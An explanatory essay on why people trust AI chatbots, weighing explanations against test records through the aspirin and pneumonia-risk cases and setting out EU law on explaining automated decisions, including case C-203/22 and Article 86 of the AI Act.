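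An explanation can also reduce misplaced trust if it makes checking easier. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Few chatbot explanations make answers easier to check in this way. For example, a reader can check that Austin is the capital of Texas at least as easily with an atlas as with a chatbot's paragraph explaining why.

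Surveys and user ratings show whether people trust chatbots, but they don't measure how often the chatbots are right. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a chatbot built for voter information rated it as trustworthy and unbiased. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports a survey in which only 40% of Americans trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote. Error rates vary across chatbots, so it would be a mistake to trust or distrust all of them equally.

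Trust may grow as the products improve. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, describes a talk in which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which was once an untrusted reference and became much more authoritative. Narayanan thinks a similar shift could take about a decade. Better accuracy may then help less than expected, because people who trust a chatbot more will probably check it less. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its users check half of its answers, 5% of the answers are mistakes that nobody catches. If its error rate falls to 6% and its users stop checking, that share rises to 6%.

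### Authority without reasons

People may also trust chatbots partly because nobody can explain how they reach their answers. Anthropologist Webb Keane and AI researcher Ambuj Tewari make this argument in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), comparing chatbots with oracles, which many societies have consulted on questions beyond ordinary human judgement. One example is the Ram Shalaka, based on a 16th-century Hindu text. The questioner puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads from there to a verse.

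Nobody can explain how the choice of square connects with the question. Keane and Tewari argue that this adds to the oracle's authority, because the answer seems to be disinterested and to come from beyond human limits. A chatbot's answer is similarly hard to trace, even for the people who built the system. According to the Romanian news site Financiarul, Keane and Tewari also say that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this difficulty, and that they don't believe most people think AI is divine.

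The comparison is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence, and it seems to conflict with the finding that explanations increase trust. If opacity makes a chatbot seem more authoritative, we might expect an explanation to make it seem less so. Both could be true, however, because the explanations in those trials gave readers reasons to believe the answer without revealing how the model produced it. Researchers could test Keane and Tewari's claim by showing people identical answers, some with a true account of the computation behind them, and measuring whether that account lowered trust.

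The comparison with oracles fits personal questions best. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 public prompts and found that people increasingly treated language models as authorities on subjective matters between 2023 and 2026. They also studied the chatbot histories of 52 volunteers, who often hadn't realised they were treating chatbots this way and were unhappy to find out. No test can measure a chatbot's error rate on questions such as "Should I quit my job?", because there is no list of right answers to check against.

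### Does trust need an explanation?

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers and doctors argued about whether it is reasonable to rely on something nobody can explain. One side holds that a good test record is enough. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended this view with examples from medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked it out in 1971. It was reasonable for patients to take it in the meantime because long experience had shown that it worked.

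Scientists have also used methods without being able to follow every step. Schliesser (2026) explains in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" when the person responsible can't survey its steps in time. Some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, are opaque in practice. Schliesser (2026) recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that physicists used them anyway. On this view, demanding an explanation from a chatbot that has passed thorough tests would mean giving up a useful tool without gaining accuracy.

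A critic can reply that aspirin is a much simpler case. Every tablet contains the same substance, and doctors prescribe it for a short list of conditions. A chatbot may change from one month to the next, and people ask it about many more subjects. Even with aspirin, decades of good results in adults hadn't shown that it was safe for children recovering from viral infections. In the early 1980s, researchers linked its use in those children to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

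The same episode also weakens the case for explanations, because it shows that people can understand how something produces its usual effect without knowing when it will do harm. By the time of the warnings, scientists had known for about ten years how aspirin relieved pain, but this hadn't alerted them to the danger. They found it by comparing children who became ill with similar children who didn't.

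A better example for supporters of explanation is a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system, which produced rules that people could read, learned from the same data that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

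The pattern was real, but only because hospitals treated asthma patients with pneumonia so intensively that fewer of them died. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. If doctors had followed the prediction and sent those patients home, the patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping their death rate low. The researchers could see this in advance because the rule was readable. They decided against using the neural network because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

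People who favour test records can reply that nobody has a rule like that for a chatbot. The model's own account may be unfaithful, and attribution graphs work for only a minority of prompts. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that existing methods couldn't reliably explain an individual medical prediction, and that thorough testing on different groups of patients was a better protection. An unfaithful explanation could even do harm, because people readily trust wrong answers that come with explanations.

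This reply is convincing for someone judging a single answer, but it doesn't explain how testers decide which cases to try. The asthma rule showed researchers exactly what to test, and even a partial explanation can help in this way. Descriptions of Claude's activations, for example, led researchers to the faulty training examples behind its replies in Russian. For present chatbots, a test record is therefore a better reason to rely on an answer than an explanation is, while explanations are most useful for finding questions where the record may be a poor guide.

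A test record is much less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a bank's system judges 95% of loan applicants correctly. A rejected applicant can't tell from that figure whether they are among the other 5%. They need to know what counted against them, in case the bank has recorded the wrong income or mixed them up with someone else. A chatbot user can usually ignore a bad answer, but the applicant has to accept the bank's decision unless they can contest it.

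An organisation can explain a decision to the person affected without giving a full account of the computation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that organisations tell people what would have led to a different result. For example, a bank could say that it refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. The bank can work this out by running the system again with different inputs, without looking inside it. The applicant learns what to correct or change, but would need evidence about how well income predicts repayment to judge whether the £45,000 threshold is justified.

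### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court ruled that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data.

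The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

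Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask an organisation for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right also covers decisions made partly by humans. The systems include ones for hiring and education and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms, ones that assess a person's creditworthiness.

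In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. According to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), it applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date. The rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before then may face an argument about whether it has any practical effect yet.

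Most chatbot answers fall outside both rights because no organisation uses them to decide anything about the person who asked. An employer that used a chatbot to rank job applicants could owe them an explanation, although neither right would require the employer to trace the network's computation. A voter who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date has suffered a real loss, but neither right would entitle them to learn why the chatbot gave that date, because its answer was information rather than a decision about them.
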